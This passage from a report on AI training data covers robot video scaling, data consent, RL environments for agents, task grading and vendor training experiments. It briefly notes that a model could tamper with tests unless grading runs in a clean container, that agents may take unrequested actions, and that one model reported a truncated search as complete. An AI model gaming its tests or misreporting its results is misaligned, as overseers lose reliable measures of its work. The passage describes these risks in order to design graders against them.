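In *EgoScale* (2026), Zheng, Niu and colleagues, mainly at the chip company NVIDIA, ran the clearest test of data volume on real robots. They trained versions of one model on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of first-person video with estimated hand movements. Each version then learned from the same small set of robot demonstrations, at most 100 per task. A two-armed robot with human-like hands had to roll up a shirt, sort cards, pick up fruit with tongs, unscrew bottle caps and transfer liquid with a syringe. Its average score, which includes credit for partly finished tasks, rose from 0.30 to 0.71 with no sign of levelling off. But the score rose by just under 0.1 for each doubling of the video, so each further gain of that size takes twice as many hours as the last.

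Human video may be better than robot recordings for the early part of training. In *HumanScale*, Ma and colleagues trained one model on 5,000 hours of first-person video and another on 5,000 hours of robot data, then trained both on the same robot demonstrations. The first model predicted the robot's movements with about 20% less error on unfamiliar tasks, but the two were almost level on familiar ones. Comparing equal hours favors human video, because people work faster than remote-controlled arms. A hundred hours of human video held about 45,000 examples, compared with 8,000 for the robot data. *HumanScale* also reports 90% success with unfamiliar objects on a real robot, but that figure comes from a comparison with a model that had skipped the early training, so it doesn't show that human video beats robot data on a real robot.

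The same group later used up to 50,000 hours of human video in *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026). In simulation, the extra video made almost no difference when the surroundings matched the robot demonstrations. When the background, lighting and clutter were different, success rose from 21.5% with 100 hours of video to 42.9% with 50,000. On real robots, adding 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot data raised average success on 20 tasks from 20.0% to 30.5%, with no further training for any of the tasks.

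Yuan and colleagues got weaker results with a smaller collection. They kept the robot data fixed and increased the human video from 1% to 100% of about 1,850 hours. In a simulated kitchen, success rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for one model design and from 39.6% to 45.4% for another. Each figure comes from 240 trials, so either gain, taken alone, could be due to chance. The models' predictions of wrist movements also improved, but their predictions of finger movements did not consistently improve. That limit may not be permanent, because Zheng and colleagues' robot got better at delicate finger work with more than ten times as much video and a different way of labelling the hand.

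All of these experiments still used robot demonstrations. In *Ego4WAM*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) taught a robot to fold cloth with 500 human demonstrations filmed for that task. When they added 100 robot demonstrations, the robot succeeded 80% of the time in familiar conditions, but with only 20 it couldn't fold the cloth. When the robot was first trained on thousands of hours of people doing other tasks and about 90 hours of other robot work, 20 robot demonstrations were enough to reach 80%.

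### Variety and accurate labels

The number of hours in a video collection is a poor measure of its value. When Sun and colleagues increased the video of 500 common tasks from 1,000 to 4,000 hours, a robot's score on long, multi-step jobs rose from 12.0 to 16.2. Expanding the collection to 12,000 hours across 6,000 tasks left that score at 16.2, and performance on precise work fell slightly as rarer tasks were added.

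In *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma and colleagues compared two series of collections, both ending in the same 5,000 hours. In one, even the 100-hour collection covered 2,288 tasks. In the other, the 100-hour collection covered only 62, and new tasks were added as the hours grew. Results improved faster in the second series, which Ma and colleagues take as a reason to increase hours and variety together. But since both series end with the same data, faster improvement implies worse results at the start, so 100 varied hours apparently taught the model more than 100 narrow ones. Variety seems to matter more here than in Sun and colleagues' result, but the two findings are compatible because Sun and colleagues' narrowest collection already had 500 tasks.

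Accurate labels can matter more than either. In *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?*, Li, Prakash and colleagues (2026) combined 150 robot demonstrations per task with 28 hours of cooking videos, in which four or five extra cameras around the room helped to locate the cook's hands. They tested real robots on six tasks.

| Human video used in training | Average success |
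|---|---|
| None | 12.0% |
| 145 hours of laboratory recordings | 19.4% |
| 28 hours of cooking, hands located by one camera | 24.7% |
| 28 hours of cooking, hands located by several cameras | 41.5% |

Five times as many hours of laboratory video did not make up the difference, although the margins of error are wide and Li and colleagues designed their training method around the natural movements in their own videos.

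Researchers disagree about how useful video is without hand labels. In *Open-HumanWAM*, a model trained on 1,000 unlabelled hours succeeded 13% of the time against new backgrounds, compared with 35% when about half of the video had labels. Sun and colleagues had better results with 15,000 unlabelled hours, which raised average success on a simulated benchmark from 3.2% to 9.5%. A further stage of training with labels added little. Perhaps unlabelled video helps only in much larger volumes, which would benefit vendors who sell it by the hour.

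One result on the same benchmark is worrying for sellers of robot data, though. OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra averaged 22.5%, ahead of every specialised robot model in Sun and colleagues' comparison. But it scored only 4% on the precision tasks, where their best video-trained model scored 22%. Robot video may keep its value longest for tasks that need exact movements.

### Permission to record and sell

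Nakata and colleagues' free collection of 415,000 hours doesn't include the audio itself, because releasing it could cause copyright problems. They publish links, timings and the code to rebuild the collection, ask users to respect the owners' rights, and remove entries on request. Each company that rebuilds it has to decide whether it may train on the result. This may leave room for vendors like David AI, since a vendor that records its own speakers can get their signed permission beforehand. A cautious lab may value that permission as much as the sound quality.

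Speakers have to consent to how their recordings will be used, as well as to being recorded. A speaker may be happy to help a model understand her accent but object to a product that talks in her voice. In the United States, a 2024 Tennessee law protects people's voices against unauthorised imitation, and Illinois requires companies to get written consent before collecting a voiceprint, a set of measurements that can identify a speaker. A vendor whose contracts mention only "research" may therefore be unable to sell the recordings to a company making synthetic voices.

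A film's studio, performers and composer may each hold rights, and permission to broadcast a scene doesn't automatically include permission to train on it. First-person video raises a different problem because it also records people who never signed anything. A factory worker may film colleagues, customers' names on boxes, and a process the employer wants to keep secret. The volunteers in Sun and colleagues' own recordings agreed to collection and research use, which wouldn't necessarily let a vendor resell the video. A vendor with 100,000 hours of video but no clear agreements may be able to sell much less than it lists.

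### Whether volume favours pure data providers

Sean Cai, an investor who writes as seanzcai, argued in January 2026 that audio and video models still need vast datasets of the kind used in pre-training. He thought this would keep high-volume producers such as David AI consistently useful. The robot experiments support his first claim for video, since more video usually helped and results were still improving with the largest datasets. For speech, the evidence that volume matters comes more from what developers say they need than from experiments of this kind.

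But *State of Data* (Cai, 2026) also describes offers of 100,000 hours of iPhone footage from sellers who hadn't established that it was suitable for training, so the volume proves very little. That is twice as much video as the largest experiment described above used. Yuan and colleagues kept only about a tenth of their 18,000 raw hours after filtering. If a buyer kept the same share of the phone footage, 10,000 hours would remain, and the buyer would still need to estimate the hand positions. Robotics researchers also haven't settled whether first-person video, remote control or hand-held grippers will work best, so a seller with one enormous collection risks having chosen the wrong method.

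Buyers don't always know what to ask for, either. Protege supplies video, audio and medical data, and has started its own research group. In *The world needs an AI lab — for Data*, its chief executive, Bobby Samuels, says labs' purchasing teams get requests as vague as "nature footage". By the time an order reaches a supplier, he says, the details that would make the footage useful have often been lost. He is advertising the research group, but the experiments on captions, variety and hand labels show how much such details can matter.

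David AI only partly fits Cai's argument. It delivers ready-made collections within a day or two, as a pure data provider would. But for custom orders, according to Sacra, David AI's researchers propose what a model should learn to do, design the recordings, run small trials and expand the successful ones to thousands of hours. This is much closer to what a research partner does, although Sacra doesn't say whether David AI trains models to test the results. Cai himself says there is also demand for small, carefully labelled datasets in less common languages, where a million hours of English would be no help.

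So the need for volume favours a pure data provider mainly when the buyer already knows what to record and how to label it. The teams that ran the robot experiments chose and filtered the videos, corrected the labels and measured the effect themselves. A lab with a similar team can buy just the recordings, but a lab without one would need the seller of 100,000 hours of phone footage to train a model on a sample first.

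## Environments and tasks for AI agents

Reinforcement learning requires the model to attempt the work itself, so recordings alone are not enough. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo et al., 2026) defines an environment as ⟨S, A, P⟩. S is the set of states the software can be in, A is the set of available actions, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a turns state s into state s′. A task adds a goal, defined by a reward function, a starting state, a limit on the length of the attempt, and a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count.

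One environment can support any number of tasks. A copy of Excel may come with hundreds, but Barber and Denain found that a coding environment often has just one, because setting up a code project in a particular state is fairly easy.

### The working parts

For example, a model acting as a calendar assistant might have to move a meeting. The starting state is a database of staff, meetings and permissions. The model has tools to list a day's events, change an event or send a message, and an action is one use of a tool with the details filled in. After each action, the environment updates the database and returns an observation, such as the changed event or an error message. The grader then checks the result against the instruction, and a reset restores the database for the next attempt.

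OpenEnv, an open-source interface between training programs and environments, has three commands. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) explains that a training program calls "reset" to begin an attempt, "step" to submit an action and "state" to look up the current state. Each step returns an observation, a numeric reward and a note of whether the attempt is over. A word game and a calendar can use the same commands, so a lab doesn't have to rewrite its training program for each one.

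Task writers have to decide how much to tell the model. In tests on a calendar environment built by the vendor Turing, agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the instruction gave exact calendar identifiers, and about 40% of the time when it described the same calendars in ordinary language.

Models often access the tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard format for describing tools to a model. Software designed to be used with a mouse needs another program to turn the model's commands into actions. Kourabi and Patel describe one such product, from the start-up HUD, which receives a command such as "click(x,y)", performs the click in the real program and returns the result.

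An agent at a command line can change files, installed packages, settings and running programs (*SWE-Residual*, 2026), so resetting the environment takes more than undoing the agent's edits to the code. Amazon's engineers had the same problem with test runs, which can alter packages and even the time zone (Yan, Wang and colleagues, *Sandman*, 2026). The simplest reset is to delete the whole copy of the environment and start another.

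### Why thousands of copies run at once

Vendors usually deliver an environment as a container, a package that includes a program and the libraries, system files and data it needs. The environment should run the same way on the lab's machines as on the vendor's. Docker is the usual format, though some environments use something lighter. For security work, labs may prefer virtual machines, which start more slowly but are better isolated, because containers share the core of the operating system with the machine they run on.

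Each attempt at a task needs its own copy of the environment. Otherwise, if the task is to move a meeting, the meeting will already have been moved when the second attempt starts. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues at Surge AI ran 16 attempts at each training task, each in a separate container (*EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, 2026). At that rate, a batch of 500 tasks needs 8,000 containers.

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single job at the Chinese lab DeepSeek can request up to 32,000 environment copies. One cluster of nearly 160 machines has run about 380,000 copies at once and serves about three million on a typical day. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that training that later model raised demand to millions of copies at once.

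Most of these copies are idle at any moment because the model is generating its next action. In Amazon's sampled runs, containers spent 74% to 91% of their lives waiting for the model. About 90% of DeepSeek's containers used no more than 5% of the processing power they had requested, so one machine could hold 3,200 of them. But an idle container still occupies memory, since the agent may return to its half-edited files. The median container lasted 17 minutes, and one in a hundred lasted more than three hours.

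Requests also arrive in bursts. In one group of training runs, Amazon's system averaged 1.8 new containers a second, but two runs starting together pushed it to 132. A vendor's environment that works well in a demonstration may be of little use to a lab if it starts slowly or can't run in parallel. Kourabi and Patel believe Anthropic makes its vendors follow specific technical frameworks in most fields.

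### Fixing a bug in a code repository

In this invented example, an online shop promises free delivery on orders of $50 or more, but a customer who spent exactly $50 was charged $5 for delivery. The shop's code gives free delivery only on totals above $50. The starting state is the repository (the project's code and its history) just before a developer fixed the fault, and the instruction is the customer's complaint.

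| Test | Original code | Model changes "greater than" to "at least" | Model abolishes the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $50 order pays nothing | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| An $80 order pays nothing | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| A $49 order pays $5 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Score | | 1 | 0 |

The $50 test has to go from failing to passing. The other two have to keep passing, because without them the model could get full marks by giving every customer free delivery.

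Yan and colleagues describe how such an attempt runs at Amazon. The training program starts a container with the old code, and the model reads files, runs commands and edits the code over many turns. When the model stops, the program extracts a patch, which is a list of the changed lines. It applies the patch in a second, clean container, restores the official tests, runs them and sends the score to the learning algorithm. Then it deletes both containers. Without the clean container, a model could tamper with the tests. For similar reasons, Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* describes keeping the grading material out of the model's reach until the model has finished.

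Before training starts, Amazon checks that the developer's own fix passes and that an empty patch fails. Two tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known public set of 500 real bugs, failed this check because an empty patch passed.

Code can pass its tests and still be poorly written. A model could make delivery free for totals above $49.99, which would pass all three tests but confuse the next programmer who read it. A researcher quoted by Barber and Denain likewise complained that tests can't distinguish a well-designed solution from one that merely works.

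### Changing the data in an office application

*Agent-Diff* (2026) grades models on tasks in copies of Slack, Google Calendar, the project tracker Linear and the file store Box. A model might have to move Thursday's budget review to Friday at 10:00 and post the new time in the finance team's channel. The grader takes a snapshot of each database table before and after the attempt. It counts a row as inserted if its identifier appears only in the second snapshot, deleted if it appears only in the first, and updated if it appears in both but the row's contents differ. The grader then compares these changes with the ones the task required.

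| Attempt | Changes in the data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the event and posts the message | One update, one insertion | Passes |
| Deletes the event, creates a new one and posts the message | One deletion, two insertions | Fails |
| Moves the event, posts the message and also emails a client | One update, two insertions | Fails |

After the second attempt, the calendar looks right on the screen, but the replies from people who had accepted the old invitation may be gone. *OpenComputer* (2026) reads data from inside desktop programs because many conditions for success don't show in a screenshot. The third attempt completed the task but also did something it wasn't asked to do. *MobileGym* (2026) compares the entire state of a simulated phone to catch such side effects, including unwanted messages.

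In the strictest version, the task's author lists every permitted change and the grader treats any other as unauthorised. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) uses this rule, after removing values such as clock times that vary between identical runs. The rule protects against kinds of damage that nobody anticipated, but the author has to remember to list legitimate side effects, such as a notification that moving a meeting may trigger.

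Another advantage of a controlled copy over the live application is that repeating a model's actions produces the same final state, provided the starting data and the software's responses are fixed. *AgentMercury* (2026) uses this property to replay and rescore old attempts, so a vendor that corrects a grader doesn't have to pay to run the model again. On a real delivery site, restaurants close and menus change, so an answer that was correct last month may now be wrong. Chakra Labs' *RL Environments are Worthless* gives this as the reason everyone builds copies.

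The copy has to behave like the original, though. *Agent-Diff* checked its copies by sending identical requests to them and to the real services, then comparing the structure of the responses. But a lab researcher told Barber and Denain that the market is full of useless imitation websites, hastily written with AI.

### Mining tasks from public code

Public code repositories contain many reported issues already paired with fixes. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) collected about 450,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) linked to such issues, from more than 30,000 repositories written mainly in Python, with licences that allow broad reuse. It kept only changes that the project had accepted, that resolved a single issue, that altered between 1 and 15 files, and that added or modified tests. This left about 153,400 candidates.

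Getting the old software to run was harder. A language model read each project's setup files and wrote an installation recipe, then tried to repair it if the installation failed. This produced a working recipe for at least one task in only 31% of the repositories. Each remaining candidate then had to meet three conditions: at least one new test failed before the developer's fix, every failing test passed after it, and no passing test began to fail.

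The process produced 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories, just under 5% of the original pull requests. Most public pull requests are therefore unsuitable for this purpose, but the process is automatic and public code is plentiful. DeepSeek used 24,667 tasks extracted from GitHub to train its V3.2 model, according to Kourabi and Patel.

In *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues extended the search to 20 programming languages and narrowed about 580,000 candidates to 32,079 tasks. They ran each candidate three times to remove unstable tests and kept an issue only if three AI judges all found its description adequate. They also released more than 120,000 tasks from pull requests with no linked issue, using a model to write the missing problem descriptions.

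Even tasks that survive such a process need checking. Prime Intellect's cleaned edition of *SWE-rebench V2* keeps only 6,275 of its tasks. But Prime Intellect's catalogue of openly available collections contains about 198,000 software tasks, so a vendor selling ordinary bug fixes from public code competes with many free alternatives. Tasks built from private code face less of this competition, which would explain the purchases of defunct start-ups that Kourabi and Patel suspect.

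### Planting bugs on purpose

Another way to get more tasks is to add bugs to a working project. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) tried five ways of doing this in 128 Python repositories and kept only the bugs that made at least one existing test fail.

| Method | Attempts that broke a test | Tasks produced |
|---|---|---|
| A model inserts a mistake into a function | 56.0% | 17,887 |
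| A model rewrites a function from its description | 35.0% | 4,173 |
| A program alters the code by rule, such as removing a loop | 40.2% | 15,641 |
| A model undoes a past pull request | 33.8% | 2,344 |
| A program combines bugs already found | 96.9% | 10,092 |

Creating all 50,137 tasks cost $1,360 and took one researcher about 20 hours. The dollar figure slightly understates the full cost, because it covers written bug reports for only about 10,000 of the bugs. But one installation can serve hundreds of tasks, while mined tasks often need different versions of the same project.

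A general-purpose model asked to add bugs to code tends to produce the same few. *SWE-at-Scale* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore trained a small model on 13,407 real bug fixes, with the repaired code as the input and the original bug as the output. In the better of its two versions, the small model describes the bug in words and another model then writes it into the code.

Three software engineers compared these planted bugs with real ones, and 61% of the time they rated the planted bug as more likely to occur in practice. They were presumably judging how typical the bugs looked, not how authentic they were. Four AI models solved 17% to 37% of the tasks, compared with 70% to 97% of SWE-bench Verified. The models may have seen that public benchmark in training, which could explain some of the gap. A machine-written bug report can also make a task hard by omitting necessary information.

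### A built world: CoreCraft

Surge AI's CoreCraft simulates Corecraft Computers, a fictional online shop for PC parts, where the model works in customer support. It contains more than 2,500 records of 14 types, including customers, orders, products, warranties, promotions and rules about which parts fit together. The records depend on one another, so answering a question about a refund may require checking the order, the product, the warranty and a promotion that ran that week.

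The model has 23 tools. Some only look up information, such as orders. Others change the shop's data, for example by processing a return, and one checks whether the parts in a planned computer are compatible. The container saves these changes, so a return the model processes early in an attempt appears in its later searches.

Mehta and colleagues say they built the shop around its tasks and included every record and tool to support varied and difficult work. Experts wrote the tasks and rubrics, and annotators filled the shop with data. In the simplest tasks, the model has to give the status of an order. In harder ones, it has to apply a returns policy, or find the faulty part of a planned computer, replace it and recalculate the price.

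The builders also included flaws found in real business data, such as conflicting times and incomplete records. One search tool returns at most ten results and doesn't warn that there may be more. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to find every November order for a product, it received exactly ten, going back only to 18 November, and reported them as the full list. This mistake can occur only in a shop with more than ten orders.

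An AI judge grades the model's final response against the experts' rubric. One criterion is that the response identifies a power supply too weak for the graphics card. In training, the score is the share of criteria met, so a response that meets seven out of eight scores 0.875. In testing, the same response fails. This kind of grading suits advice and emails to customers. When the model was supposed to change a record, comparing the databases would be a more direct check than reading the model's account of what it did.

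CoreCraft packages tasks, data, a tool server and instructions that a lab can connect to its own training program. Surge reports that training a model on 1,000 of the tasks improved its performance both in the shop and on tasks outside it.

### What makes a task long

Customers increasingly want tasks that cross several applications. Kourabi and Patel describe combining Slack, a browser and a code editor, then having a simulated colleague ask for a change halfway through. Prime Intellect's *Own Your Intelligence* mentions 2,500 tasks built with the chip company NVIDIA for training on long business workflows. In the Sequoia Capital talk, Foody said that agents mostly don't train on anything over ten hours, and that the industry needs tasks that would take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours. His company sells such tasks. The length of a task is also a poor guide to what it teaches. Looking up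 500 unrelated phone numbers takes many hours, but a model could start afresh for each number and do just as well.

A task is effectively long when later steps depend on earlier ones. If a task has 50 such steps, each with a 98% chance of success, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result, the chance of finishing correctly is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If the model corrects half of its mistakes, each step becomes 99% reliable and the chance rises to about 60%. Long tasks can therefore reward a model for checking its work much more than short tasks do.

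Environments also need actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, because an agent that can undo everything has little reason to be careful. *No Task Fails Every Time* puts sent emails, deleted records and altered contracts in its most serious class of damage. An agent may also have to clean up after another agent. *SWE-Residual* gives it the original request and a machine on which an earlier agent has already worked, but no handover notes.

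One task in *SWE-Marathon* (2026) requires an agent to build a Slack-like chat service that runs on three connected servers. The grader shuts down one server, and the other two must keep working. It also shuts down a component that relays messages between the servers, and the service must find another route for messages within five seconds. A separate check covers how easy the service is to use. A design decision in the first hour can make these tests impossible to pass, however good the later code is.

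Most jobs also involve dealing with other people, which Foody thinks AI tests have neglected. When he asks people how much of their work requires this, most say 60% or 70%. He estimates that around 1% of AI tests measure it. These are rough figures from a vendor, but even in CoreCraft, the model mostly works alone with a database.

### Records of real work and made-up exercises

Code histories are unusually good raw material because they contain most of what a task needs. The bug report can serve as the instruction, the old version as the starting state and the developer's tests as the grader. Other records of work lack some of these parts. A screen recording of an accountant shows every click but not why she rejected an invoice, and nobody can reproduce her work without the files she had open. A message log may contain the request and the argument about it but not the decision, if that was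 made in a meeting.

Such records do show what people ask for and where they get stuck. Barber and Denain say that Cursor, a coding tool company, can build training tasks from its users' data. Kourabi and Patel make a similar point about Google, whose product managers can see how hundreds of millions of people use its documents and spreadsheets. However, Kourabi and Patel expect internal politics to slow Google down.

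Someone who invents a task knows the answer, controls the difficulty and can produce variations without exposing anyone's private messages. In Prime Intellect's *General Agent* (2026), one AI agent writes new tasks in a game with another, without human involvement. But invented tasks can be too tidy. Badertdinov and colleagues' *SWE-rebench V2* uses real code histories instead, because artificial bugs may lack the noise and ambiguity of real reports.

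*SWE-smith* includes a small comparison of artificial bugs with bugs derived from real changes. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the same model separately on successful attempts at fixing each kind of bug, then tested it on real bugs. It solved 9.2% after training on bugs made by undoing pull requests, 8.8% with bugs made by rewriting functions, 8.6% with bugs made by rule-based changes, and 5.7% with bugs that a model had inserted on request. The differences among the first three are well within the margin of error. So artificial tasks can be about as useful as ones derived from real changes, at least in code, but the method of making them matters.

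For office work, vendors often build environments from real cases or data. Foody described how lawyers from leading firms write a scenario based on a case they worked on, then outline the emails, messages and files that would have existed. Models help fill in the documents, and the lawyers write the questions and rubrics. Halluminate, which sells environments for finance, says it used anonymised data from real private transactions for 88 problems on investigating a company before buying it. Both methods keep some of the awkward details of a real case and add a starting point, question and grader, which the original records lacked.

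### Whether labs buy environments or tasks

Chakra Labs argues that copies of apps like Slack and Salesforce get too much attention, because labs are buying tasks and the environment is only a way to deliver them. It compares an environment to a practice book for the SAT, the American college entrance exam, which is only as useful as its questions. It says good tasks are hard, realistic, possible to grade reliably and difficult to cheat on. Its rule of thumb is that a model given five tries at each task should solve fewer than 30% of them.

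Chakra sells tasks, so the argument favours its own product. The argument fits some of the evidence. Foody says customers most often pay Mercor by the task, and Surge designed CoreCraft around tasks. But OpenAI has bought hundreds of imitation websites, according to Kourabi and Patel, and can reuse them to train later models. Chakra's website advertises environments too.

The environment also shapes the tasks more than the analogy suggests. A question in a practice book doesn't depend much on the paper, whereas the November orders task depends on a search tool that stops at ten results with no warning. An expert can't write that task for a shop whose tools always return everything. A lab that already has a convincing copy of an application may well need only more tasks for it, but better tasks won't help much if the copy is poor.

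## How purchased tasks change a model

A lab that has bought a task and a working environment has its model attempt the task many times. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used form of RL, these attempts make up a group. Each attempt gets an advantage, a number for how much better or worse it did than the group as a whole:

Advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

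The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread around the mean. Suppose a model tries 16 times to move a meeting in a calendar, and 4 attempts pass. A pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each pass gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

Training then adjusts the likelihood of every fragment of text in the 16 attempts in proportion to the advantage, with a limit that keeps each update small. All the fragments in an attempt share one advantage, so if a passing attempt opened the wrong calendar before finding the right one, training rewards that mistake too. Over thousands of attempts this should do little harm, because the same mistake will also appear in failed attempts.

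If all 16 attempts pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero, and the lab has wasted its computing.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. A single pass among 16 attempts gets an advantage of +3.87, more than twice what each pass gets when there are four. This is useful if the pass is genuine, but Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rufus-Air* that the division also hides how large the difference in scores was. If fifteen attempts score 0 and an AI grader gives one partial credit of 0.1, that attempt gets the same advantage as a complete success, though the 0.1 may be only grading noise. Chang and colleagues, who worked at Amazon, trained a web search agent with and without the division. The version without it scored higher at every check, ranging from 55.8 to 64.8 against 49.7 to 58.7. DeepSeek also subtracts the mean but leaves out the division,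 according to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025).

### How hard a task should be

Vendors need to make tasks that the lab's model sometimes passes. If the model has a chance p of passing a task, its chance of passing at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Pass rate | At least one pass in 16 attempts | In 64 attempts | In 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 47% | 72% |
| 2% | 28% | 73% | 92% |
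| 5% | 56% | 96% | 99.9% |

If a model passes a task 2% of the time, a lab will usually see no passes in 16 attempts but will probably see at least one in 64. Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

A task that the model never passes may be impossible, perhaps because a file is missing. One founder would accept such a task only if a second expert had solved it without seeing the answer. Another interviewee suggested including some tasks with a 0% pass rate alongside others at 5% and 30%, since the model can learn from the hardest tasks once it has improved on the rest.

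A lab might discard a task as too easy when the model's pass rate reaches about 70%. The scores still vary, since the chance that all 16 attempts pass is only 0.3%. But the model has less left to learn from the task, and a harder one would make better use of the computing power.

Chang and colleagues at Amazon filtered their web search questions more strictly, because each attempt could use tools up to 100 times. They started with 36,614 questions and removed the roughly one quarter that the model could answer from memory. They then had the model try each remaining question eight times. It solved 31.4% of them all eight times and never solved 15.5%. They kept only the questions it had solved one to three times, which left about 2,200.

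Difficulty depends on the model as much as on the task. A batch that suited a lab's model in spring may be too easy for its successor in autumn. Rubrics that give partial scores, as CoreCraft's do in training, make it less important to match difficulty to the model precisely, because the model can learn from a group of attempts even if none fully succeeds.

### Imitating the successes

Barber and Denain report that labs also use successful attempts as examples for the model to imitate during mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training. One interviewee thought this use might not drive purchases yet, but expected it to become more important as designers started building environments for it.

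DeepSeek uses imitation to combine skills. It used RL to train specialist models in areas such as mathematics, programming and web search, then trained a single general model on examples they produced. The general model did only slightly worse than the specialists, and further RL closed the gap. A task that a lab buys to train one specialist can therefore also affect a general model that never attempted it.

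A model may learn less from the same number of tasks if it is trained only by imitation. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) compares imitation with RL on machine-generated tool-use tasks. A small model trained with RL improved much more than one trained to imitate a larger model's attempts. The paper attributes this to the far more varied attempts that RL produces, which is plausible, though the larger model's examples may also have been poor.

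Imitation can prepare a model for RL. If imitation raises the pass rate on a task from 0.1% to 5%, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts goes from under 2% to 56%. Chang and colleagues trained their model on nine million public examples before starting RL, partly to give it enough early successes.

Tasks can also serve as tests if the lab keeps them out of training. Mercor has published 480 tasks in law, banking and consulting as a benchmark called APEX-Agents, and sells similar tasks for training. Each task takes place in a simulated company with its own documents, spreadsheets and messages, and no company appears in both the benchmark and the training tasks.

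### Surge's experiment with CoreCraft

The best-known vendor experiment on transfer comes from Surge. Mehta and colleagues randomly split CoreCraft's tasks into 1,000 for training and 150 for testing. They trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion weights, for one pass through the training tasks, then tested it on the held-out tasks and three outside benchmarks.

| Test | Before training | After training |
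|---|---|---|
| CoreCraft, held-out tasks | 25.37% | 36.76% |
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, several tools at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| τ²-Bench Retail, customer service in another simulated shop | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon, long tasks across 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The held-out tasks use the same shop, tools and kinds of request as the training tasks, so improvement there was likely. The τ²-Bench result is also less surprising, since that benchmark involves serving a shop's customers. Toolathlon is better evidence of transfer because its 108 tasks include managing servers and grading students' coursework. Mehta and colleagues ran Toolathlon three times for each version of the model. The number of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 10 to 19, so the model became more reliable as well as better on average.

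Mehta and colleagues think the improvement carried over because CoreCraft has varied tasks, expert-written rubrics and realistic workflows. They didn't test this explanation, which would have required training another copy of GLM 4.6 on a worse version of the shop, perhaps with machine-written tasks or cruder rubrics, and comparing the results. They leave such comparisons, and tests on other base models, to future work. They also argue that the Toolathlon gains were broadest on tasks structured like CoreCraft's, but they break down scores by category only for the trained model, so readers can't check where the gains were.

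The experiment is good evidence that training in CoreCraft helped this model. It doesn't show that labs need environments of CoreCraft's quality, though that conclusion would help Surge sell more of them.

### Mercor's training runs

Mercor has published a longer series of experiments. For the earliest, it gave 874 expert-written tasks to Applied Compute, a company that trains AI agents for businesses. Applied Compute didn't filter the tasks or change the rubrics. *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) reports that training GLM 4.6 on these tasks nearly doubled its pass rate on APEX-Agents and tripled it in corporate law. The overall pass rate started at only 3.8%, so it rose by less than four percentage points.

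Applied Compute then trained the newer GLM 4.7 on almost 2,000 tasks. *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trained model scored 26.6% in corporate law, the highest score on the benchmark at the time. After training, the model ran code in 98% of its attempts, up from 19%, and took 43 steps on average, down from 72.

According to a footnote, the trained and untrained models used different harnesses, which makes the effect of the data harder to isolate. A harness is the program that connects a model to its tools and manages its work. Foody and colleagues say the untrained model's harness often leads to better scores, so the mismatch may have hidden part of the gain.

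Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) shows that a harness can have a large effect on a model's score. Before the training run it reports, engineers read through a model's failures and found that many had little to do with its ability. Some software was missing, and a slideshow tool returned nothing even when it had worked. Fixing these faults and making the harness more forgiving raised an untrained model's average score from 22.74% to 28.69%. Mercor estimates that one pass through the training tasks with the old harness would have raised the score by about as much.

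With the harness repaired, Mercor trained Qwen3.5-397B, a larger open model, on 1,928 expert-written tasks. The model's pass rate rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. Mercor released the model, the training program and the records of its tests, so outsiders can check the result.

Training added between 10 and 12 points in total, while Mercor's best single adjustment to the algorithm, which stopped the tasks with the longest attempts from dominating training, added 3.9. Mercor concludes that data mattered more than the choice of algorithm, but the total includes the algorithm's contribution. Mercor also compared algorithms on only one set of tasks, so the experiment can't separate the experts' contribution from the gain that any suitable practice tasks would have produced.

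### What carried over from Mercor's tasks

In *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set*, Robinson (2026) tested the trained version of GLM 4.7 on other benchmarks. Its Toolathlon score rose from 26.5% to 34.6%. On GDPval, where experts compare a model's work with a professional's in 44 occupations, its share of wins and ties rose from 55.0% to 62.7%, though Robinson ran this test only once. On APEX, a Mercor benchmark of professional reasoning without tools, its score rose from 52.5% to 58.2%.

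On APEX, the model improved most clearly in medicine, which was not in its training tasks. Its finance score fell slightly despite training on finance tasks, though the fall was within the margin of error. Robinson attributes the improvement in medicine to better working habits. On one diagnostic task, the model chose the right categories of test both before and after training, but before training it left out details such as which veins to scan. If habits like keeping important details account for much of the gain, a lab might be able to teach them with cheaper tasks than ones written by lawyers and bankers.

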